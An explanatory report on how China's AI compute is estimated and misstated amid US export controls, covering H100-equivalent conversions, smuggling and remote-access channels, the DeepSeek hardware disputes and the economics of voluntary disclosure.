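# Incentives to misstate Chinese AI compute in the US–China rivalry

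## What is counted as China's AI compute, and how well is it known?

AI compute is the capacity of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. The United States and China both treat it as a strategic resource. Since October 2022, the US government has used export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools to limit how much compute China can get. Judging whether the controls work requires knowing how much China has, but no public register records this. Companies, officials, analysts and campaigners publish or leak estimates, and many of them benefit from a particular answer. A Chinese laboratory with smuggled chips has reason to keep quiet about them, while a Chinese chipmaker looking for customers has reason to boast. American firms and advocates cite high or low figures to argue for looser or tighter rules. Such motives are a reason to check a figure, but they don't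 show that it is false.

China's AI compute is hard to measure, even for parties with no stake in the answer. Federal Reserve (2026) staff charted the growth of large AI computing systems around the world, but warned that their Chinese data covered only verified systems and should be treated as a lower bound. They left China out of their chart of planned systems because they lacked information.

### The H100-equivalent

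AI chips differ so much in speed that a simple count is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts therefore convert each chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a chip that the US company Nvidia introduced in 2022. They divide the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. (Eight-bit numbers are a low-precision format that suits AI work.) To total a mixed stock, they multiply the number of chips of each model by that model's ratio and add the results. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, its older A100 as about 0.32, and the 910C, from the Chinese company Huawei's Ascend family, as about 0.77.

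The unit measures only arithmetic. It leaves out how much memory a chip has, how fast the chip can read that memory, how quickly it exchanges data with other chips, and how good its software is. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to stay within US limits, has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200, an improved H100, but its memory is fast. Memory speed matters a great deal when a finished model answers users, because the chip must fetch the model's parameters again for each piece of text it writes, and the arithmetic units often wait for the memory. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, put Chinese purchases of the H20 at nearly 1.5 million chips, or about 224,000 H100e, and judged the H20 arguably better than the H100 at serving models. The 224,000 figure is a fair guide to what those chips add to training, but it greatly understates how many users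 they can serve.

The H100e may overstate Huawei's chips, though it probably understates another large part of China's stock. Epoch AI, the research group whose conversion method ChinaTalk uses, cautions that Huawei's rated speeds may not match performance in real use. ChinaTalk calls the quality of the chips and their software an open question until outsiders test them.

Epoch AI has begun to publish an alternative to the H100e, the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists the index among the group's work of November 2026. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Most published figures for China still use the H100e.

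### The controls since 2022

In 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, a list of organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. Controls on AI chips themselves began in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, barred sales to China of chips above set limits on arithmetic speed and on the rate at which chips exchange data. Nvidia's A100 exceeded those limits, and the company responded with the A800 and H800, which kept nearly all the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in a year.

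In October 2023 BIS extended the limits to cover both models, and Nvidia released the much slower H20. In April 2025 BIS required a licence for the H20 as well, which stopped its sale. Washington lifted the restriction in July 2025, but Beijing then curbed imports of the chip, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) recounts.

The largest loosening of US chip export controls came in December 2025, when the Trump administration approved sales of the H200 to China after a dispute in which estimates of Huawei's output played a part. BIS put the decision into law the next month with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which introduced case-by-case review of licence applications for the H200, its equivalents and less powerful chips, in place of a presumption of refusal.

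Deliveries lagged behind approval. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, added that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that by mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping chips of the H200's generation to China, after $2.4 billion of licensed sales in its third quarter.

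Washington has meanwhile turned to remote access, the use by Chinese companies of chips in data centres outside China, usually by renting. For years this was generally lawful. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight, explained that BIS guidance issued on 31 May 2026 requires a licence for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China to receive advanced chips, wherever the company is located. The guidance covered chips that Chinese groups buy abroad, but largely not those they rent from others. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets renting too. BIS says it is meant to stop Chinese users from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

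The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", across one data centre or several linked ones. BIS calculates this by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of each operation. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also extends the licence requirement to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those for qualifying US-owned buyers. Sales of the most advanced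 chips to China remain banned, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

Because the limits have moved so often, whether a chip counts as restricted depends on the date. The same H800 in a Shanghai data centre may have been bought lawfully in the summer of 2023 or smuggled in 2024, so the presence of Nvidia hardware in China does not by itself show that a company broke the rules.

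### Four channels

Chinese users get compute in four ways: legal purchases of foreign chips, smuggling, domestic production and remote access. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated the compute from each and added the estimates together. The total is the stock of compute at roughly the end of 2025, not the flow, which is the amount added over a period.

| Channel | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
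|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | about 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The four estimates are of very different quality. The estimate of legal purchases is the firmest, because Nvidia and its US competitor AMD are public companies whose filings show much of what they sold. Even here, the choice of unit matters, because the H20 makes up about three quarters of the legally bought chips by number but just under half of their compute in H100e.

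Huawei accounts for most domestic production. Zakaria counted about 600,000 of its 910B chips and 650,000 of its 910Cs, which together equal some 700,000 H100e, more than three quarters of the domestic total. Nine smaller makers, including Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin, supply the rest. The chip counts draw on company reports, but the range in H100e is wide because nobody is sure how to convert the chips.

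For smuggled compute, the top of the range is seven times the bottom, and a single event can shift the central estimate. Zakaria's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after US prosecutors charged people linked to the server maker Supermicro with a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Epoch used indictments and press investigations to estimate a total of 660,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Each group's central figure falls inside the other's range, so the two estimates do not conflict, but both are highly uncertain.

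Remote access is the largest entry and the one Zakaria trusts least. He assigned ranges to known projects, added a multiplier for projects nobody has found, and ran a simulation that repeatedly drew random values from those ranges. The most important known project is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses with the US company Oracle. Zakaria thought the delay in sending data over long distances probably ruled out using remote capacity for large training runs. A reader replied under the article that such delays should hardly matter for training and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a more likely obstacle. The reader's argument about delays is stronger, because the chips that train a model together sit near one another, and the user's distance from them makes little difference.

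Working separately from Zakaria, Nick Corvino estimated for ChinaTalk how much compute China would need to train its models and serve their users. This demand-side estimate also came to roughly 2.8 million H100e. The agreement is encouraging, but two estimates with wide error bars can match by luck, and ChinaTalk is confident only that the total is right within an order of magnitude. The supply-side tally also ignores chips that have burnt out and leaves out the H200, whose sale to China was still pending when Zakaria wrote.

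### How scope changes the share

In April 2026 Epoch published a figure that looks very different from ChinaTalk's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest US cloud companies, and that their share had been falling. ChinaTalk, taking a world total of 20 million H100e from Epoch's own data, wrote that China had access to about an eighth. (2.8 million out of 20 million is in fact 14%, nearer a seventh.)

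Epoch's and ChinaTalk's estimates differ mainly in what they include. Epoch counted Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers had bought, and stated that it left out smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Limiting ChinaTalk's tally to the same scope gives nearly the same share as Epoch's, and adding back each omitted part raises that share.

| What counts as China's | H100e, from ChinaTalk's entries | Share of 20 million |
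|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign chips and Huawei's | 1.16 million | 6% |
| The same, plus other Chinese makers | 1.37 million | 7% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| The same, plus remote access | 2.84 million | 14% |

The share grows by a factor of about 2.4 from top to bottom. The 90% range on ChinaTalk's total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, spans a factor of 2.7. The choice of what to count therefore changes the answer almost as much as all the acknowledged uncertainty in the count. Speakers can cite a reputable source for a share of a twentieth if they want China to look weak, or an eighth if they want it to look strong.

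The right scope depends on the purpose. Ownership better measures what China would keep if Washington cut off its access to foreign data centres, as the November rule begins to do, while access better measures what Chinese laboratories could use in early 2026. Combining an American share by ownership with a Chinese share by access counts some chips twice. Oracle's chips in the Johor cluster, for example, count as American by ownership and as Chinese by access.

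A figure from October 2026 uses another scope, counting chips by where they are, regardless of who owns or rents them. Epoch AI traced chips through customs records and domestic production data, and its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. China's share is close to the 9% that ChinaTalk's entries imply for chips on Chinese soil, although the periods differ.

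It can even be unclear whether chips count as being in China. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November 2026 while Beijing withheld approval to import them, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 matches an H100 in peak arithmetic, so these chips alone exceed the total for ChinaTalk's legal channel. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but the chips add no compute for a laboratory in Beijing that cannot get them across the border.

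The Hong Kong figure also fits poorly with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion of licensed third-quarter sales had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a third of the roughly $12,000 that Chinese buyers paid for the far slower H20. Both figures can be right only if most of the stockpile had not yet been recorded as sales to China, for instance because Nvidia or its partners still owned it.

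The date of a compute figure matters as much as the places it covers. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A share or total for the end of 2025 was therefore out of date by the end of 2026, and anyone who quotes ChinaTalk's 2.8 million as a current figure is describing a time when the world had much less AI compute.

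### Forms of misstatement

Here, a misstatement is a false figure, or a true one that someone has chosen, framed or withheld so that the audience draws a wrong conclusion. Misstatements take four forms, which require different checks.

A false figure is the plainest form of misstatement and often the hardest to prove, because proof requires knowing the true figure. The 90% range for smuggled chips runs from under 200,000 to over 1.3 million H100e, so almost any number a party might give is compatible with the evidence. Specific claims, such as that a named company bought a particular shipment, are easier to prove false.

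Selective figures are accurate but omit context that would change their meaning. An advocate might warn of "up to 1.3 million" smuggled H100e, and an opponent might reply that the number could be below 200,000, with both quoting the same estimate. Old figures can mislead in the same way. Nothing suggests that Kessler's "minimal" was wrong in July 2026, but it would mislead an audience in November, after a quarter with $2.4 billion of sales.

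A change of unit or scope is harder to notice because the number itself is still correct. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, uses Epoch's October data to put China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18% by number and about 10% by computing power. The shares differ because China relies more on slower chips. People also confuse units without intending to mislead. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024. ChinaTalk recorded this as 140,000 H100e, while Epoch, allowing for the slower A100s among those chips, converts it to 103,000 H100e. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, October 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips. This agrees with Epoch's count of 466,000 chips, but it would be an error if it came from ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000, which is in H100e and corresponds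 to about 378,000 chips.

Chip quantities are also reported in units of power. On 4 December 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells data on chip supply, repeated its claim that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) supports the claim with trade statistics, but converting gigawatts into compute requires assumptions about the chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of server and cooling power, 1.5 gigawatts is about 1.1 million H100e. If the chips were all B200s at 2 kilowatts each, it would be nearly 1.9 million. Both results are too low if the firm's figure covers the chips alone. Any of these totals would exceed the central estimates of ChinaTalk and Epoch, though SemiAnalysis may also be counting chips that arrived in 2026.

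The fourth form is silence, which leaves nothing to check. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served companies headquartered in China, and none would tell him. Cloud companies have ordinary reasons to keep their customers' business private, so a refusal is weak evidence that they have anything to hide, but it still makes compute harder to estimate. Counting only disclosed or verified compute gives an estimate that is too low, as the Federal Reserve's staff warned about their own chart. Using a multiplier to account for the rest, as Zakaria did, requires guessing how much there is.

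## Why would a Chinese lab hide the chips it has?

A Chinese laboratory may hide restricted chips because US officials can use an admission to cut off its supply. It also has to consider the Chinese government, which wants companies to buy Chinese chips. It has more at stake than American cloud companies, which may keep quiet about Chinese customers for ordinary commercial reasons. The longest-running argument about concealment concerns DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou. In January 2025 critics accused it of publishing a small figure to hide tens of thousands of chips, and in February 2026 a US official made a new accusation about its next model. The published figure and part of the official's accusation have held up well.

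### What an admission could cost in Washington

Nvidia has never had permission to sell the H100 in China, so a Chinese lab that admitted training on H100s would be confessing to activity that is illegal under US law. If DeepSeek had trained on them, it would have an incentive to conceal it, Gregory Allen reasoned in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

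American courts can do little to a company that has no business in the United States, but the Commerce Department can add it to the Entity List, which would put its lawful purchases of US technology at risk. Chinese companies have had more to lose since H200 sales became possible in January 2026. *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the official who accused DeepSeek in February 2026 would not say how this would affect its chances of buying H200s. A listing does not stop all supply, however. Blacklisted Chinese universities still obtained Nvidia chips, according to records reported in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026).

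An admission would also endanger the chips' suppliers. Details of which model a lab owns, how many it has and when it got them would help investigators narrow down the possible sellers. According to CSIS, journalists at The Information interviewed participants in eight H100 smuggling networks in mid-2024, and each network gave evidence of completed sales to China worth more than $100 million. When smugglers learned of a coming inspection, some copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines, a trick that would fail if the Chinese buyer published an inventory.

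Arrests have made the danger to brokers more concrete. Singapore arrested three people early in 2025 on suspicion of helping to smuggle chips to China. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counted four US federal cases since 2025 in which prosecutors described the use of shell companies and false paperwork to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. A CBS investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or resold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

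The manufacturer may come under investigation as well. Fifteen national security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department on 17 November 2026 to examine whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers or middlemen after receiving evidence that they were diverting chips. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation organised the letter. ChinaTechNews.com's *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) noted that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. A Chinese lab that described how it got its chips would supply evidence for such an inquiry and would probably lose its source.

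Labs that rent chips abroad have faced a similar problem since the November 2026 rule on remote access. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 chips, which together provide 2.7 times the compute at which a data centre serving Chinese companies needs a licence. If a lab named the foreign data centre it used for a run of that size, the operator might have to choose between its Chinese customer and its supply of new chips. The host government might object too. Wright (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* that the Commerce Department plans to monitor chip flows and consider penalties, including import restrictions, for countries that flout the rules.

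Even a lab that has broken no rules may prefer not to disclose its chips, because Washington tends to close legal routes once it learns how much compute passes through them. Former officials told CSIS that the Biden administration had realised by December 2022 that sales of the A800 and H800 were defeating the purpose of its controls. It banned both chips in October 2023. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when the May 2026 guidance on foreign subsidiaries came out, US officials feared Chinese companies had already used the subsidiary loophole to acquire Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation, and they wrote in December 2026 that suppliers and investors were already pulling back from anything related to China.

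One laboratory's admission could hurt the others. After the February accusation, Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that the case showed why exporting any AI chips to China was dangerous. If Washington had stopped all such exports in response, Chinese companies that had bought only licensed chips would have suffered too.

### Beijing as a second audience

China does not enforce US export controls. Selling an H100 in Shenzhen is not an offence, although importing goods without declaring them breaks Chinese customs law. A lab therefore has little to fear from the Chinese police for owning restricted chips. But it depends on the government for import approvals and subsidies, and the government wants it to buy from Huawei and other Chinese makers.

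Beijing has applied this pressure mainly by holding up imports, as it did with the H20 in 2025. In December 2025, four days after President Trump approved the H200 for China, the White House AI adviser David Sacks said that the Chinese were rejecting that chip too because they wanted "semiconductor independence". *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*, a Bloomberg report carried by TTNews, notes that Sacks relied on an unspecified news article and that Beijing had not publicly accepted or refused the chip. Sacks had also backed the sale as a way to take customers from Huawei, so it suited him to blame the poor response on Beijing's loyalty to Huawei. But later events support his claim, since Beijing was still keeping the H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong out of the mainland in November 2026.

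In December 2025, Beijing was also weighing incentives worth up to $70 billion for the domestic chip industry. It can more easily justify support on that scale if Chinese labs appear to succeed with Chinese chips.

DeepSeek became part of China's self-sufficiency story early. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting in February 2025 at which Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that a network of more than 2,000 companies was working towards 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. CSIS also quotes a Chinese state outlet that celebrated DeepSeek and Huawei joining forces to break through US restrictions. It would then be awkward for DeepSeek to announce that its best model had needed Nvidia's newest chips.

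By contrast, laboratories gladly publicise their use of Chinese chips. In a recruitment advertisement, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) boasts of an image model trained "entirely on domestic chips". Epoch AI quotes the advertisement in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* and guesses that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips to run finished models but rarely to pre-train large ones. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.) If so, anyone who relied on such announcements would overestimate how much Chinese laboratories use domestic chips for training. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, so it has less to lose in Washington than most of its rivals and more reason to please Beijing.

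Still, Beijing's pressure has not stopped laboratories from naming the Nvidia chips they use. DeepSeek named the H800 in 2024, and Moonshot AI, a Beijing laboratory, disclosed the same chip for models it released in July 2025 and January 2026. Chinese companies could buy the H800 lawfully until October 2023, so naming it carried little risk of trouble with Washington. The risk from Beijing may also have been small, since a chip bought years earlier takes no new orders away from Huawei. The disclosures suggest that, at least up to early 2026, laboratories hid chips more from fear of Washington than from fear of Beijing.

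### The argument over DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to trade. High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the first export controls, according to Financial Times reporting cited by CSIS. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the following month. American technology shares then fell, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day. Much of the excitement was about a training cost of less than $6 million.

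DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that V3 was trained on a cluster of 2,048 H800s and used 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text) took 2.664 million GPU-hours, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and the final stage of training took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour to get a cost of $5.576 million, which it said excluded earlier research and experiments.

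Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which sells training data to American laboratories, told CNBC that he suspected DeepSeek had "about 50,000 H100s" and could not talk about them because of the export controls. Elon Musk replied, "Obviously." Sherwood News' *The trillion-dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* (2025) noted that there was no evidence at the time that DeepSeek had used smuggled chips. Two days later, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote in *DeepSeek Debates* (2025) that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and the much slower H20. They warned that this was "not the same as 50,000 H100".

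| Source | Chips | What the figure covers | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2,048 H800s | Cluster for one training run | about 2,000 |
| Wang | about 50,000 H100s | DeepSeek's whole stock | about 50,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | about 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s | Stock shared with High-Flyer | about 24,500 |

The number of H20s comes from CSIS's account of SemiAnalysis's work, and some of them may still have been on order. Because the H20 is so slow, SemiAnalysis's 50,000 chips amount to about half the compute that Wang described. They also imply much less smuggling, since the H20s and H800s could all have been bought legally. Only the 10,000 H100s, a fifth of the total, must have reached China illegally, if they were there at all. SemiAnalysis based its breakdown on anonymous industry sources, and outsiders cannot check it.

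DeepSeek's report that it trained V3 on 2,048 chips and SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 chips can both be true. The run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which is just under 57 days on 2,048 chips. A stock of 50,000 chips provides 438 million GPU-hours in a year, and the V3 run would use 0.6% of that. A company with that many chips could therefore train a model on 2,048 of them and report the run truthfully, while using the rest to serve users, run experiments or trade shares for High-Flyer.

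Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the cost in the V3 report. Their figure covers buying the whole stock of chips, while DeepSeek's is what it would cost to rent a small part of that stock for eight weeks.

Several checks support DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours. A standard rule estimates training arithmetic at six operations for each token and each parameter that the model uses to process it. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, so pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing by the reported GPU-hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly a sixth of the H800's peak 8-bit speed, which is a plausible efficiency. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours, 10% below DeepSeek's total.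 These checks all rely on the number of tokens DeepSeek reported. If it trained on more text than that, it would also have needed more GPU-hours.

It is harder to establish whether the chips were really H800s. The best evidence comes from V3's design. The H800 exchanges data with other chips at about half the H100's speed, and DeepSeek worked hard to keep its chips busy during those exchanges. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that such techniques are ideal for chips with slow connections, and Allen accepted this as strong evidence that DeepSeek had used many H800s. This does not rule out H100s elsewhere in the company, and Allen noted Chinese press reports that DeepSeek had trained R1 on H100s.

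Allen thus found that DeepSeek had a motive to lie about its hardware, but he found no proof that it had lied. The machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert had called it deceptive to price a model by its final training run alone. Allen replied that "it is not DeepSeek that is being deceptive", because the V3 report was clear about what its cost figure left out. That seems fair, although the report's summary gives 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3's "full training" and the exclusions don't appear until the introduction.

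Patel and colleagues also thought that DeepSeek had deliberately left compute out of the R1 paper, because the amount would have shown that it had more chips than its reputation for thrift suggested. That would give DeepSeek a commercial motive to hide its compute even if none of its chips were smuggled. In the version of the paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek put R1's training at about 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000, in addition to the cost of V3. This is about 5% of V3's total. If the number is right, R1's training was too small to reveal a large hidden stock, so DeepSeek had little reason to keep the figure secret.

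### The Blackwell accusation

On 23 February 2026 an anonymous senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not ship to China. The official said the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia. The US government also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that might reveal its use of American chips. This expectation made the accusation hard to refute, since a model with no trace of Nvidia hardware would also be consistent with it.

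The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and neither DeepSeek nor the Commerce Department responded. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "expansive use of export controls" and to politicising trade, but the statement Reuters quoted did not address whether DeepSeek had the chips. The accusation came while H200 shipments were stalled, and opponents of those sales immediately cited it.

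DeepSeek released the model, V4, in April. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the number of parameters, the amount of training text and even the learning rates. But its sections on infrastructure and pre-training omit the type and number of chips, the GPU-hours and the cost, all of which the V3 report gave. The paper does mention that DeepSeek tested one of its methods for overlapping calculation and communication on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips. DeepSeek published code for the Nvidia version.

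According to the published details, V4-Pro, the larger version of V4, uses 49 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the same rule as before, its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3's. At V3's reported speed, that would have taken about 160 days on 2,048 H800s, or about 33 days on the 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek. V4's size is therefore no evidence that DeepSeek had Blackwells.

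Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* provided more direct evidence in November 2026. A model's parameters start out as random numbers, and the way a chip generates them depends on how many processor cores it has. The researchers found remnants of these starting values in V4's published parameters. Those in the smaller version, V4-Flash, matched a Blackwell chip with 148 cores, and those in V4-Pro matched one with 152. For V4-Flash, the researchers reproduced the match on a physical Blackwell chip and ruled out the only other explanation they knew of, specially configured AMD hardware. They considered that explanation very unlikely for V4-Pro.

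Owen (2026) notes in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that the group's leader, Will DePue, used to work at OpenAI, a competitor of DeepSeek. His background matters less than it would for an anonymous claim, because anyone can download V4 and repeat the analysis.

The findings support the official's main claim but do not prove it. They show which kind of chip created V4's starting values. DeepSeek could have moved the model to other hardware for the months of training that followed, but it would have had little reason to. The findings fit the official's prediction about hidden traces less well. DeepSeek did not name its training chip, but it released V4 with this evidence still inside, so either it did not try to remove such signs or it did not know this one existed.

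There is still no public evidence that the chips were in Inner Mongolia, and their location affects whether anyone broke the law. Unemployment Labs says its method cannot show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them. If they were in Inner Mongolia, somebody almost certainly broke US export rules, since there are no reports of a licence for Blackwell sales to China. But DeepSeek might have rented them in Malaysia, for example, which was generally lawful before November 2026. It might also have acquired them through a foreign subsidiary, as US officials feared other Chinese companies had done.

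The quantities are also modest. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, with a range of 750 to 6,000. At about 2.5 H100e each, the central estimate is 5,000 to 6,250 H100e. Even if smugglers supplied every chip, that would be little more than 1% of ChinaTalk's central estimate for smuggled compute in China. Like DeepSeek's own figure for V3, this estimate covers only one training run, so it does not show how many Blackwells the company can use in total.

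### Pleading scarcity

Labs have reasons to hide chips, but some also complain publicly that they have too few. In July 2024 Liang told an interviewer that DeepSeek had never lacked money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said that because of US restrictions, Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results.

A Chinese lab can benefit from saying it is short of chips. If it trails its American rivals, it can tell investors that the cause is a lack of chips, which more money might fix, rather than a lack of talent. It can cite the shortage when it asks the Chinese government for subsidies, a share of Huawei's output or permission to import H200s. US officials may also see a lab that seems short of chips as a less urgent target for new restrictions.

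Liang's remark fits these motives poorly. He said in the same interview that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money in the short term, so there were no investors to persuade. The complaint also helped the American side of the argument, since Allen cited it in the CSIS report as evidence that the controls were working. In that respect it was a statement against interest, and so more credible than a complaint from a company seeking funds. The claim about needing two to four times the compute is weaker. CSIS takes it to refer to the disadvantage of using H800s instead of H100s. But five months after the interview, DeepSeek reported that V3 had nearly eliminated the delays caused by communication between chips, which is where the H800 is worse than the H100. Either DeepSeek had largely solved the problem by then, or the original estimate was too high.

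DeepSeek has not told everyone that it is short of chips. When a rush of new users in early 2025 caused outages and forced it to suspend registrations, the company blamed cyberattacks. Allen thought a shortage of computing capacity was far more likely, but offered no direct evidence against the cyberattack explanation. DeepSeek had a reason to prefer that explanation, since customers may leave a company that admits it cannot meet demand. In job advertisements, DeepSeek boasted of access to tens of thousands of GPUs without limits on use, according to Patel and colleagues.

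The advertisements and Liang's complaint are compatible. DeepSeek had about 150 employees in January 2025, so a stock of 50,000 chips would have been more than 300 per employee. But that stock, at about 24,500 H100e, would have had only an eighth of the compute of a single cluster at its American competitor, Musk's xAI, which held 200,000 H100s. At about the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company lacked the GPUs to meet demand for a new model. A laboratory's statement that it needs more chips is therefore little evidence of how many it has, and DeepSeek could have been hiding 10,000 H100s while truthfully complaining that it was short of compute.

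## What can be inferred when a lab does not name its hardware?

DeepSeek named its chips in the V3 report but not in the V4 paper, and researchers later found traces of Blackwell chips in V4. This case does not establish a general rule that a lab has something to hide when it does not name its hardware. Economists worked out in the early 1980s that this inference is sound only if disclosure has no downside for the lab and outsiders can check what it discloses. AI labs rarely meet either condition.

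### How silence can come to mean the worst

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a single seller of boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet about the number of apples in a box but cannot lie, because buyers can count them afterwards. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller promises nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

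Economists call this process unravelling. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and who can choose whether to show them:

1. Suppose that only students with 3.8 or more show their grades. The silent students then average 2.9, so observers assume that any silent student has 2.9.
2. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 now gain by showing their grades. Once they do, the silent students average only 2.45.
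3. Students between 2.45 and 2.9 then gain by showing theirs, which lowers the average again. This continues until silence implies a 2.0.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misreport them. Buyers respond with what he called "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable. In his second case, the buyer has time for only a few facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those reported.

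Under this argument, a lab with no restricted chips would name its hardware to clear itself with US officials. A lab with a few would then admit to them so that officials don't suspect it of having thousands. In the end, only the labs with the most to hide would stay silent.

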